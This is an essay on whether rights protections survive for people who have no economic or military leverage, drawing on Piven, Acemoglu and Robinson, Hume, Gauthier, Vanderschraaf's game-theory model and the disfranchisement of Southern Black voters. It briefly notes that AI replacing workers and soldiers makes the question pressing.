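# Do rights protections survive for people with no economic or military leverage?

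## What leverage is, and the questions it raises about rights

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948, starts from the principle that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, regardless of how strong or useful they are. But strength has mattered in how people actually gained rights. American workers got bargaining rights after a wave of mass strikes, and English landowners and merchants got limits on the crown after a civil war and a revolution. Philosophers, historians and economists have long argued over whether the law protects people because they are people, or protects only those whom somebody powerful needs or fears, leaving everyone else to depend on goodwill.

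### Leverage and its forms

Leverage is a group's ability to impose a cost on those who hold power, by withholding something they need or by force. The sociologist Frances Fox Piven, in the *American Sociological Review* (2008), gives examples of most of its forms, and the economists Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, supply the one for taxes and wealth:

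- Labour: the American strikes of the 1930s forced the concessions in the Wagner Act, the federal law on which union rights rested.
- Taxes and wealth: English landowners and merchants grew rich enough in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries to challenge kings who had taxed them arbitrarily.
- Military service: colonial elites could not have beaten Britain in the American Revolution without ordinary people, and paid for their support with popular rights in the new state constitutions.
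- Revolt: rioting crowds in late medieval cities forced the authorities to set up early systems of poor relief.
- Leaving: an English law of 1349 tied workers to their employers, which would have been pointless if their departure had cost the employers nothing.

People at the bottom of society sometimes win, though most accounts of power imply that they never would. Those accounts start from things a person can own or control, such as money, weapons or prestige, which are concentrated at the top. Piven instead starts from cooperation, and argues that anyone who contributes to a shared activity has some potential power over the others who rely on it. In an interview with Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, Piven said that if nannies and maids stay home, the lawyers and accountants who employ them may not get to work either.

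The power that comes from being needed is only potential. To use it, people usually have to break rules that exist partly to stop them. They have to notice that others depend on them, which is hard when everyone around them treats their work as trivial. They also have to act together and survive a stoppage of cooperation that they depend on too. A group can therefore be indispensable and still be very badly off. Leverage can also disappear without anyone attacking the group that holds it, if the employer or the army finds another way to get the job done. Writers on this subject call people "superfluous" when an economy or a state can do without them, a term that describes how others treat them rather than what they are worth.

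Almost everyone has some leverage. Piven argues that even idle and unemployed people have a little, because others rely on them to follow the ordinary norms of civic life. This is probably true, but if every poor person who might throw a brick has leverage, then any gain by the poor can be attributed to leverage, and no evidence could count against the theory that rights depend on it. The useful cases are those in which a group's ability to disrupt or harm others was clearly very small or clearly fell.

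### Why a vote is not leverage

Votes and lawsuits also let people put pressure on the powerful, but they are legal powers, which work only while officials honour the rules that grant them. Acemoglu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between "de jure" power, which comes from political institutions, and the "de facto" power of groups that can revolt, hire soldiers or stage costly protests whatever the constitution provides. In their account, de facto power depends on a group's wealth and its ability to get its members to act together. De facto power also affects whether those in office follow the constitution.

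Piven does not accept this distinction. She counts voting as a case of power through dependence, because politicians need votes to stay in office. But they need votes only as long as someone allows voters to register, counts the ballots and makes losing incumbents leave.

The American South shows what can happen when nobody enforces a constitutional right. Black men in the South gained the vote after the Civil War, and their turnout was near 90 percent in many elections. In *Democracy, Anti-Democracy, and the Canon* (2000), the legal scholar Richard Pildes describes how white Democrats took the vote away, first through violence, fraud and gerrymandering and then through new state constitutions. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896. By 1900, two years after its new constitution, it had 5,320, and by 1910 it had 730. In Alabama, 181,471 Black men were eligible to vote in 1900,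 but only about 3,000 were registered after the 1901 constitution took effect. Officials probably inflated some of the earlier registration figures to hide ballot-stuffing, but nobody disputes the collapse. Throughout these years, the federal constitution still included the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny the vote on grounds of race.

One of the men shut out was Jackson Giles, the janitor of the federal courthouse in Montgomery, Alabama, who had voted there from 1871 to 1901. Until 1903, the state let veterans, their descendants and anyone of "good character" who understood a citizen's duties register easily for life. Registrars registered white men under these rules but turned Giles away. He sued on behalf of more than five thousand others in the county, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, in *Giles v. Harris* (1903).

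Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, gave two reasons for refusing relief. If the whole registration scheme was a fraud, as Giles alleged, the court could not join in the fraud by adding another name to the list. And if the white population meant to keep Black men from voting, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them". Unless the court sent its own officers to supervise Alabama's elections, he reasoned, its order would have no practical effect. Holmes concluded that, apart from possible damages to individuals, relief would have to come from the people of the state or from the political branches in Washington.

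The political branches did not help. Between 1869 and 1900, the House of Representatives threw out Southern election results in more than thirty cases because of fraud, violence or intimidation against Black voters. But by 1904, as Pildes recounts, it was sending the question of the new constitutions back to the courts. Giles had a constitutional right, a lawyer and a hearing at the Supreme Court, but he still could not vote.

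A miners' strike stops coal production whether or not a judge approves. But American employers and governments used troops to break many strikes in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and Piven observes that strikers did better when politicians feared the reaction of sympathetic voters. Unions later used their influence in elections to defend some of what they had won by striking. Leverage and legal powers often reinforce each other, so when a group has both, it is hard to tell which one is protecting its rights.

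### Human rights as moral claims and as law

People use the phrase "human rights" in at least two senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights*, following the philosopher James Nickel, defines them in the moral sense as basic guarantees that people have simply because they are people. They serve as standards for criticising a government whether or not it recognises them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* lists the claim that such rights exist apart from law among those that most often provoke scepticism. But the moral sense is useful because, without it, a critic of Alabama in 1903 could have said only that the state had broken federal law, and would have had nothing to say if Congress had repealed that law first.

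Human rights in the legal sense are rules that governments have agreed to. The 1948 Declaration only partly fits this definition. Forty-eight states voted for it, none voted against and eight abstained, according to the United Nations fact sheet *The International Bill of Human Rights*. But a declaration carries moral weight without binding anyone in law, as the Australian Human Rights Commission explains. A covenant is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. The General Assembly did not turn the Declaration into treaties until 1966, when it adopted two covenants.

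The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as fair trials, freedom of expression and the vote. Governments may suspend some of these rights in a public emergency, but they may never suspend others, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, and recognition as a person before the law. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights includes social security and an adequate standard of living, which matter most to people whose work nobody wants to buy. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was more cautious about economic and social rights, making their realisation depend on each state's resources.

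A person who believes that a state has violated the civil and political covenant can complain to the Human Rights Committee if the state has also accepted an additional treaty, the first Optional Protocol. The complainant must first have tried every remedy available in that country. The state then has six months to explain itself. After considering both sides in private, the committee sends its views to the state and the complainant, but it has no police to enforce them. International law of this sort is a legal power in the sense above, but a rather weak one, because it relies on the accused government's cooperation.

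Rights protection is what a person can in fact count on from law and officials, as distinct from the moral claim and the legal text. Giles, for example, had a strong moral claim and good law but almost no protection. Measuring protection means looking at what happens at the registrar's desk, in the police station or at the office that pays out relief, and especially at what a person can do after an official refuses.

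### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about power and rights often slide between three questions:

- Do others owe rights to people who have no power?
- Did leverage cause rulers to grant the rights that people now have?
- Does protection last once the leverage behind it has gone?

The Southern vote shows that answering one of these questions does little to settle the others. Even if Alabama owed Black men the vote, that would not explain why they got it. In 1867 Congress made race-blind suffrage a condition for readmitting the defeated states to the Union, with federal troops there to enforce it. Force clearly backed the grant, but it was mostly the Union's rather than the new voters' own, although Black soldiers had fought in the Union army.

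We also can't tell from the right's origin how long it would last, and any claim that a right survived needs to specify a date. The troops withdrew in 1877, but Pildes cites figures showing that two-thirds of adult Black men in the South still voted in the 1880 presidential election, and that half still voted in key races for governor even in the 1890s. An observer in 1885 could reasonably have concluded that the right no longer depended on the army. By 1910, that conclusion would have looked foolish. Decades later, the share of Alabama's Black adults who were registered to vote rose from 19 percent just before the Voting Rights Act of 1965 to 52 percent by 1967.

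Even careful work can answer one of these questions while assuming an answer to another. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites widened the vote to head off revolution. Their theory of why rulers grant rights works only if the vote is a lasting concession, and their model assumes that elites cannot take it back. They defend this assumption on the ground that excluding people becomes relatively difficult once they have the vote and have formed parties. Disfranchisers in the American South took the vote from Black citizens even though it required years of organised violence and fraud, and even though the business community was partly willing to accept Black voters.

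Gains won through leverage can outlast it. Piven finds that American reforms shrank after the protests behind them died down, but that some lasted, including the abolition of slavery. If AI comes to replace workers and soldiers, the most important question will be whether protections outlast leverage, because people could lose their leverage without any change in the law.

### Four views, and what would count against them

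The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), held that we would owe kindness, but not justice, to creatures too weak ever to resist us. This is a claim about what people owe one another, so history cannot refute it directly, but an example can count against it. If a guardian secretly spends the savings of someone too disabled to work or fight back, most people would say that the guardian has robbed that person, and "unkind" would seem too weak a word.

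Acemoglu and Robinson represent the view that rulers protect the people they need or fear. This view would be undermined if a group gained dependable protection while being neither useful nor dangerous to rulers, or kept it for generations after it had stopped being either. A group with strong leverage and no rights would also count against the view, but less so, because a defender could reply that the group never managed to use its leverage.

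Hannah Arendt argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that people with no government to represent and protect them lost the rights that others had called inalienable. On this view, belonging to a state is necessary for protection but doesn't guarantee it, so Giles, a citizen who lost his vote, is not a counterexample. Stateless people who can still rely on courts and officials would be evidence against it.

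The remaining view is that rights can hold without leverage, because courts, habits, convictions and allies continue to uphold them after the original pressure has gone. It resembles what Acemoglu and Robinson call the Enlightenment view, that elites widened the vote because their values had changed. They think changing values played some part, especially in women's suffrage, but that fear of revolution did more to bring in the poor. The view that rights can hold without leverage would be weakened if, in one country after another, protections failed soon after a group lost its leverage, while the law on paper stayed the same. The South after 1890 fits that pattern only in part. The Fifteenth Amendment remained in place after federal force had gone, but Southern landowners still needed Black labour while they were taking away the Black vote.

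## The view that justice holds only among people who can help or harm one another

Hume's claim that we owe the powerless kindness but not justice is one step in his argument that rules of justice exist only because they are useful. He makes this argument in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, by imagining changes that would make the rules useless and asking whether anyone would still have a reason to keep them. He mostly uses "justice" to mean rules about property and promises, which is narrower than what people now mean by rights.

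### Hume's argument from usefulness

Hume thinks justice is useful only when goods are limited but not desperately short, and people are selfish but able to see the advantage of having rules. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, without any work, nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours, because anyone who lost something could take another just as good. People already treat air and water this way. Property would be equally pointless if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves. Justice also has no use when goods are desperately short, so the survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will keep them alive.

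Hume's argument about abundance applies only where every individual has plenty. It would not apply to an immensely rich country where a few people owned everything, because the rest would still need rules to get a share. Plentiful food also does not prevent assault or false imprisonment, although Hume expected people in a world of abundance to be kind as well as rich.

Hume then imagines creatures who live among us and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". We would owe them only kindness, under the "laws of humanity", and they could own nothing against our will. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he writes. His reason is the same as in the case of abundance. A rule that restrained the strong would not benefit them, since they lose nothing by taking what they like.

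Hume thought that animals were plainly in the position of his imaginary creatures, but he was more guarded about people. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that the Indians were in that position too, and that Europeans then threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording implies that the Europeans were wrong, though he never explains why. He added that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery and denied them all property, but he believed that women could usually use their charm to escape this and share in men's rights. Neither group is therefore a clear example of his creatures. The philosopher Brian Barry pointed out that human beings would be in the creatures' position if we ever met a species with much better technology.

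Hume did not mention equality of power in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, argues that he added it later because he was thinking about women. The *Treatise* had described the strict rules of chastity that society imposed on women, which raised the question of whether they had any part in making those rules. Baier also finds a gap in Hume's argument, because rules may cover powerless people who have no say in them, just as laws made by adults can give children rights. She suggests reading Hume charitably, as claiming only that the powerless cannot depend on being protected. On that reading, he is making a prediction that history can test.

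### Worth as a price and morality as a bargain

A century before Hume, Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a person's worth is the price others would give for the use of that person's power, and that the buyer sets this price. An able commander is worth a great deal when war is near and much less in peacetime, while an honest judge is worth a lot in peace. Hobbes was describing how people value one another, not whom justice covers. But his example shows that if rights depended on usefulness, the commander's rights would weaken when peace came, even though he was as skilled and brave as before.

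The fullest modern version of the view is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier starts from the observation that people who each pursue their own interest often end up worse off than they need to be. In Hume's example, farmers could all save more of their crops by helping one another in turn, but each harvests alone because nobody trusts the others to return the favour. Gauthier proposes that morality consists of the limits on self-interest that rational people would agree to in order to gain from cooperating. He is therefore a contractarian, someone who derives moral rules from an agreement, and a mutual-advantage theorist, someone who treats justice as rules that each party keeps because all who keep them gain. In *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, Margaret Moore explains that the view is attractive because everyone accepts self-interest as a motive, so if moral rules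 serve our interests, it is clear why we would obey them.

Gauthier acknowledged that the agreement leaves out anyone who has nothing to bring to it. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality" (quoted in economist Robert Sugden's *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's vulnerability objection*, 2021). He expected some readers to find this offensive, and answered by asking what weight a moral intuition can have if morality is to fit within rational choice (quoted in Chad Van Schoelandt's *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, 2022).

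### The vulnerability objection

Many philosophers have taken this exclusion to prove that the theory is wrong. The vulnerability objection is that mutual-advantage theories imply we owe nothing in justice to people who cannot contribute, although they need it most. Andrew Lister traces this objection through several writers in *Justice and Reciprocity* (2010). Allen Buchanan called the target "justice as self-interested reciprocity". Martha Nussbaum pressed the objection on behalf of disabled people in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). Barry objected more broadly that when one side is much stronger, it can dominate instead of cooperating, so a theory that requires only mutual benefit will permit terms that most people would call deeply unjust.

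Allan Gibbard thought Barry had overlooked a position in between, in which people treat well those who treat them well, and do so on principle rather than as a strategy. Barry replied that this is returning like for like, so it still leaves out anyone who has nothing to return.

Lina Eriksson (2022) explains in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* that people can be vulnerable in this sense in two ways. They may be unable to produce anything that others want, or unable to threaten or even inconvenience anyone. A rational egoist, someone who cares only about their own interests, has no reason to show restraint towards a person who lacks both kinds of leverage. Eriksson adds that most vulnerable people can contribute something, but less than they need to live, so including them leaves less for everyone else.

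### Rights that rest on being a person

The rival view is that people have rights because they are persons, with their own interests or dignity, regardless of what they can do for others. The American philosopher John Rawls held a version of it. As Lister explains, Rawls thought that we owe justice to everyone who can form an idea of a good life and have a sense of justice, including people who never make a net contribution to production. Rawls also denied that giving people whatever they could extract by threats was a conception of justice at all.

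Critics doubt that Rawls fully escaped the objection. He worked out his principles for people who cooperate throughout their lives and postponed the question of permanent disabilities. Nussbaum pointed out that people with serious mental impairments may lack the two capacities he named. Samuel Freeman replied that Rawls called the capacities sufficient for being owed justice but never called them necessary. That is a fair reading, but it leaves open what gives rights to someone without those capacities. One answer starts from the fact that all people are vulnerable and dependent on one another. Lowry (2018), in *Universalism Vulnerability and Egalitarianism*, thinks this is a better starting point than the traditional liberal picture of the person. But Lowry worries that, taken alone, it supports only a duty to see that everyone has enough, and would miss unfairness to a disabled person who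 has enough but less than others.

Lister keeps a role for reciprocity by separating people who won't contribute from people who can't. Someone who could do their part but refuses is treating others as less than equals, while a severely disabled person who produces nothing is not. He therefore makes duties to share fairly depend on an assurance that others will do their part if they are able. Some duties hold even without that assurance: we must not murder or torture people, and we must save a drowning man if we can do so with little effort or risk, even if he would not have done the same for us.

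Critics of this view rely heavily on judgements about cases, such as that of the guardian who steals from a disabled ward. Gauthier would give those judgements no weight, but only because he assumes that morality must fit within rational choice, which his critics deny. The case of Hobbes's commander also supports the critics. Nothing about him changed when the war ended, so it is hard to see why other people should become free to rob him.

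Motive is a harder problem for the rival view that justice is also owed to people with no power to help or harm others. That view gives a selfish and powerful person no reason to do what he owes. Jackson Giles, for example, had a moral claim to vote, but Alabama still did not register him.

### Vanderschraaf's game

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has tried to answer the vulnerability objection without giving up mutual advantage. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he argued that his opponents had assumed a "Contribution Requirement", under which only people who contribute may receive anything. He thinks the theory doesn't need this requirement. Without it, he concluded, the theory might even be too inclusive, because it might require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals.

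His book *Strategic Justice* (2019) supports the argument with a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Eriksson describes how it works:

1. The players meet over many rounds, with no fixed end. In each round a player is either active or inactive.
2. An active player is either a provider, who produces a good, or an active recipient. An inactive player can only be a passive recipient. Chance decides who plays which role.
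3. Each player meets one partner per round and changes partners between rounds.
4. A provider who meets an active recipient offers a share of the good. The recipient can accept the offer, or reject it and destroy the good, in which case both get nothing.
5. A provider who meets an inactive recipient decides alone how much to hand over, if anything. The recipient can do nothing about it.

When a provider's partner is helpless, nothing in a single round stops the provider from keeping everything, but his reputation does. A player is innocent until he offers another innocent player less than half, and guilty from then on. Providers give half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject all offers from a guilty one, even generous offers.

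A provider who meets an innocent, inactive partner can gain an extra half once by keeping the whole good. After that, active recipients destroy what he produces, and he gets nothing when he is a recipient. If the game is likely to go on for long enough, he loses more by cheating than he gains. Sharing is therefore an equilibrium, meaning each player does best by following the rule as long as the others do. Someone who is inactive in every round never makes an offer, so she never becomes guilty and keeps receiving her half.

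Every player in the game is helpless some of the time, as people are in childhood, illness and sleep. Van Schoelandt remarks that hardly any society has held that people lose their claims to justice when they sleep. If the players are helpless often enough, they all do better when providers share with everyone than when providers keep everything or share only with active recipients.

### A simplified example

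A small calculation shows how often is enough. It is much simpler than Vanderschraaf's game, because it leaves out active recipients and punishment and compares only two rules. In each dealing, a woman is either the provider of a good worth 1 or the helpless party. Her utility, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to her, is the square root of her share, so the first half of the good matters more to her than the second.

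Let *q* be the fraction of her dealings in which she is helpless. If everyone shares equally, she always gets half, and her utility is √0.5, or about 0.707. If nobody shares, she gets 1 when she is the provider and 0 when she is helpless, which averages 1 − *q*. She prefers sharing when 0.707 is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above about 0.29.

| Fraction of dealings in which she is helpless | Utility if all share equally | Utility if nobody shares |
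|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.707 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.707 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.5 |

Vanderschraaf found the same threshold, 0.2929, for a player who meets only inactive recipients whenever he is the provider. This threshold depends on how much people dislike going without. If the woman valued the good in proportion to its size, she would prefer sharing only if she were helpless in more than half of her dealings.

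### Whether the able would include the permanently helpless

Eriksson accepts the mathematics but thinks Vanderschraaf compared the wrong rules. Able people could instead share with everyone except those who will never be able to provide. This rule would cover children, the sick and the injured, but exclude people with severe and permanent disabilities. The able would do better under it because they would divide the same amount among fewer people.

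The simplified example supports this. Suppose the woman is helpless in 40 percent of her dealings, and one in ten of the people she provides for is permanently helpless. Sharing with everyone gives her 0.707. If she keeps the whole good whenever her partner is permanently helpless, and still receives half when she is helpless herself, she gets about 0.725. The gain is small, but a rational egoist would take it. It disappears only if she can't tell who is permanently helpless, and Eriksson thinks she usually can, rather easily.

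The threat of punishment doesn't repair the argument, because, as Eriksson observes, selfish people will follow almost any rule if the punishments are suitable. Vanderschraaf would need to explain why they would choose to punish someone for failing to share with people they would all be better off excluding.

Eriksson considers other philosophers' attempts to show that everyone does contribute. Disability depends partly on how a society builds things, since a person who can't climb stairs may work without difficulty in a building with ramps. But egoists would pay for the ramps only if the extra work was worth more to them than the ramps cost. Disabled people might instead earn their share by giving love to those who provide for them. Eriksson objects that this would put their lives at the mercy of people who could abuse them freely, and would do nothing for anyone who depended on a person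 nobody could love. Disabled people might also contribute by obeying the law, but nobody would give much in return for the obedience of a person who could do little harm by breaking it.

Sugden agrees that the relationship between the able and the permanently helpless brings no mutual advantage, but he does not think this matters much. His model is based on working-class communities in Britain before the welfare state, where workers took up a collection for a sick colleague. In each round of the model, one worker falls sick, and the others pay in if that worker is in good standing. Anyone who fails to pay when the rule requires it loses good standing until they have paid in again. Sugden then adds some people who fall sick like the rest but can never pay, and who always count as in good standing. If there aren't too many of them, it is still in every able worker's interest to keep to the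 rule.

Two selfish people would never have started such an arrangement if one of them could not help the other. But once it exists, Sugden argues, it is a small mental step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". People would take that step out of humanity, and self-interest would then help keep the new rule going. Hume took humanity seriously as an obligation. He thought a father had a duty to care for his children and the rich had a duty to relieve people in need. Sugden points out that in Hume's time the law required every British parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes.

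Ivana Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, is less confident that humanity protects the weak. People feel for strangers but mostly act for those close to them. They can decide how much to do, and nothing obliges them to put the interests of the weak ahead of their own or to ask what the weak want. Zagorac takes an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which travellers with advanced technology find a planet near ecological collapse. The inhabitants refuse to leave, and the travellers, meaning well, move them by force.

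Parish relief suggests that less depends on the word "humanity" than either writer implies. Once a law sets out who must pay and who may claim, a pauper may be able to insist on relief, whatever feeling motivated the law. The important question is whether the law holds when the people who pay for the relief would rather not.

Van Schoelandt distinguishes three complaints that are often treated as one. One is that a mutual-advantage society could never protect the vulnerable, and Vanderschraaf's game is enough to refute it. Another is that such a society would not be guaranteed to protect them. Van Schoelandt concedes this but answers that a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice. Von Platz (2022), in *The silver bullet*, thinks a guarantee is exactly what critics were asking for. Their objection, he says, is that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in every relevant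 situation, so an example in which selfish people happen to show such concern does not answer it. Mutual advantage probably does fail for this reason as an account of what people owe one another, because whether an act is wrong should not depend on how often the wrongdoer expects to be ill.

The remaining objection is that protection would be improbable. Van Schoelandt leaves that question open for research into what makes protection more or less likely. Mutual advantage can be a good guide to how people behave even if it is a poor theory of what they owe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* likewise distinguishes using games to explain moral rules from using them to justify those rules. Eriksson thinks explanation may be the more promising use. Humans may have evolved to share with the helpless in general because distinguishing the permanently helpless from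 the temporarily helpless was not worth the effort.

### Rulers who never expect to be dependent

Vanderschraaf's players share because they take turns being helpless. A ruler who never expects to be helpless has a *q* of zero. In the simplified example, he gets 1 if nobody shares and 0.707 if everyone does, so self-interest gives him no reason to want the sharing rule. Illness and old age may not change this, because *q* counts only the occasions on which a person has to rely on the common rule. A ruler with private doctors and loyal guards could be bedridden for years without relying on it.

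Punishment might also fail against a ruler who needs nothing that others make and whose goods nobody else can spoil. In the full game, a guilty player suffers because active recipients destroy what he produces and other providers refuse to feed him. The active recipients' power to destroy the good is a form of leverage. Inactive players have none, and are safe only because other people use theirs against anyone who cheats them. This ruler could be guilty without suffering either punishment. The helpless would then lose their protection even though their own condition hadn't changed, because the people who used to punish on their behalf would have become helpless too.

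Such a ruler might have other reasons to share. He might expect to lose office one day and want the rules to protect him afterwards, or he might not be able to tell easily which of his subjects he will need. He might also be kind, and kindness takes less sacrifice when there is more to share. Suppose that in the simplified example providers gave the helpless 1 percent of the good instead of half. Someone who was never helpless would lose only about half of one percent of his utility. He would still be better off giving nothing, but very little fellow-feeling would be enough to make up the difference. If the good were large enough, 1 percent of it might keep people in comfort. But like Hume's creatures, they would have it only by permission, and the ruler could reduce their share whenever he liked.

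## The view that rulers protect the people they need or fear

Many political economists think that most rights began when rulers needed something from people, such as taxes or military service, or feared what people would do without rights. On this view, even a ruler who never expects to be helpless may have to grant rights. The view is about what caused rulers to grant rights, so someone who accepts it can still believe that rulers owed people those rights all along.

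In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on the origins of democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) treat politics as a conflict in which nearly every policy favours one group at another's expense. The group with more power gets the policy it prefers, so people want political rights mainly for what those rights will bring them. They quote J. R. Stephens, a member of the Chartist movement for working men's votes in Britain, who called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question, a bread and cheese question" in 1839.

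### A rich elite and a poor majority

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) presents the best-known version of the theory. In its model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that has a real chance of overthrowing it in some years but not in others.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | share of the population that is poor | 0.8 |
| hᵖ, hʳ | capital (land, tools and skills) of each poor and each rich person | 50 and 300 |
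| H | average capital per person | 100 |
| A | yearly income from a unit of capital in the market, where the state can tax it | 1 |
| B | yearly income from a unit of capital at home, where the state cannot | 0.4 |
| τ | tax rate, with the proceeds going to everyone equally | 0 to 0.6 |
| β | value today of one unit of income a year from now | 0.9 |
| µ | share of the economy that survives a revolution | 0.6 in threatening years, 0 in quiet years |
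| q | chance that any given year is threatening | 0.1 |

The tax rate stops at 60 percent because above that people would do better to move their capital out of the market. Each year has the same steps:

1. Everyone learns whether the year is threatening or quiet.
2. The elite decides whether to give the poor the vote. If it doesn't, it sets the tax rate itself.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds and leaves the elite with nothing.
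4. If the poor have the vote and do not revolt, they set the tax rate, that year and every year afterwards. As the majority, they choose the highest rate that works.

### When revolt pays

Without any redistribution, a poor person earns Ahᵖ, or 50 a year. After a revolution the poor divide whatever survives, so each of them gets µAH/λ a year from then on. In a threatening year that comes to 0.6 × 100 ÷ 0.8, or 75. Revolt pays if

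µAH/λ > Ahᵖ, or, more simply, µ > λhᵖ/H.

The right-hand side is the share of all income that the poor already receive, 40 percent in the example. They gain from a revolution if more than that share of income would survive it. In quiet years, the poor are too disorganised to carry one out successfully, so µ is zero and they do not revolt.

The elite can try to buy off a revolt. A tax of 60 percent would raise a poor person's income to 80, but the elite would stop paying as soon as a quiet year came. The next table compares the value of each outcome, counting all future income. With β at 0.9, a steady income is worth ten times its yearly amount.

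| Outcome, starting in a threatening year | Worth to a poor person | Worth to a rich person |
|---|---|---|
| No concession and no revolt | 500 | 3,000 |
| Transfers, but only in threatening years | 557 | 2,772 |
| The vote | 800 | 1,800 |
| Revolution | 750 | 0 |

The elite would much rather pay transfers to the poor than give up power. But the poor would gain more from a revolution than from transfers, so the elite gives them the vote.

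### The commitment problem

The elite could keep power at a lower cost than democracy if the poor trusted it. Suppose it paid each poor person 25 every year, including quiet years with no threat of revolution. Each poor person would then have 75 a year, as much as a revolution offers but less than the 80 they would get with the vote. Each rich person would keep 200 a year, compared with 180 under democracy. But the poor have no reason to believe the offer, because the rich would gain by breaking it. A rich person's income is worth 2,000 if the elite keeps its promise, and about 2,430 if it stops paying in a quiet year and concedes the vote when the next threat comes.

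This is a commitment problem, because a ruler cannot credibly promise benefits that would continue after the present threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves it by letting them set taxes even in years when they pose no threat. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), which explains why Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won that year's prize, includes a simpler model that isolates this step. In that model, the elite would never give up power if the two sides could make binding promises, however dangerous the masses were.

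People who threaten revolution all the time may be less likely to get the vote than people who threaten it only occasionally. If nine years in ten were threatening, temporary transfers would be worth 773 to a poor person, and the elite could stay in power by paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, with the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century while Britain and France widened the franchise. The German case is an awkward fit because men over 25 could vote there after 1870. But as Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge, landlords controlled the rural vote and parliament could not appoint ministers, so voting gave German workers little control over the government.

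### What the correction changes

In the 2000 paper, the elite pays transfers if threats are more frequent than a certain level, about 81 percent of years in the example, and gives the vote if they are less frequent. Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction in 2018. *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides by Acemoglu (2026), presents the revised result, which has a middle range where neither outcome is certain, from about 31 to 81 percent of years in the example.

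Suppose half of all years are threatening. If the poor expect to get the vote at the next threat, taking a transfer now and waiting is worth about 775 to them, more than a revolution, so the elite would rather pay now and put off the vote. But if it always did so, the poor would stop expecting the vote, and transfers alone are worth only 665, less than a revolution. The elite therefore sometimes gives the vote and sometimes offers only money, and the poor sometimes revolt.

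The original example, with a threat in one year out of ten, is outside this range. Waiting is worth only 672 in that example, even to people who are sure of getting the vote next time. The correction mostly affects the claim that a threatened elite will always prevent a revolution. It doesn't change what happens when nobody can threaten the elite.

### People who cannot revolt

If µ is zero in every year, a revolution is worth nothing to the poor, who already have an income worth 500. The elite therefore sets a tax rate of zero, never extends the franchise and keeps its 3,000. The outcome is the same if µ is positive but never rises above 0.4, because the poor would still lose by revolting. Toscani (2013), in *Why High Human Capital Makes Good Revolutionaries*, describes a similar result by Conley and Temimi, in whose model a weak group never gets the vote.

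The poor in the example keep their 50 a year only because they own some capital and the elite cannot tax them for its own benefit. In the Academy's simpler model, the elite can tax people for its own benefit. If people would not gain from a revolution, the elite sets a tax of 100 percent, and they retreat into informal work and keep only the income they can hide.

Acemoglu also considers an elite that can pay for repression. If repression is cheap enough, the elite uses it even against people who could otherwise force it to give them the vote. The more unequal the society, the more the elite is willing to spend, because a poor majority with the vote would tax it more heavily. So if repression becomes cheaper, people can lose their protection even when they are as strong and organised as before.

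### Taxpayers and soldiers

Rulers may also need people whom they have no particular reason to fear. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the money and men to fight wars, and conceded rights and representative institutions in return. Bargaining mattered most in places like the Dutch cities, where merchants held much of the wealth. In Russia, where there was less money to borrow or tax, rulers relied more on force.

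In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi argued that even a ruler who wants as much revenue as possible has reason to accept limits, because collecting taxes from people who resist is expensive. Taxpayers comply more readily if they trust the ruler to keep his side of the bargain and believe that other people are paying too. A parliament that must consent to taxes can help persuade them of both.

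Economists have since proposed related reasons for elites to share power or secure other people's property. Toscani describes a model by Aidt, Daunton and Dutta in which the rich give the middle class the vote so that it will take on part of the tax burden. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) models an elite that protects other people's property to encourage them to invest. The people who gain in these models don't have to threaten a revolution, but they do have something the elite wants. A ruler who can live on oil revenue has much less reason to make such a bargain.

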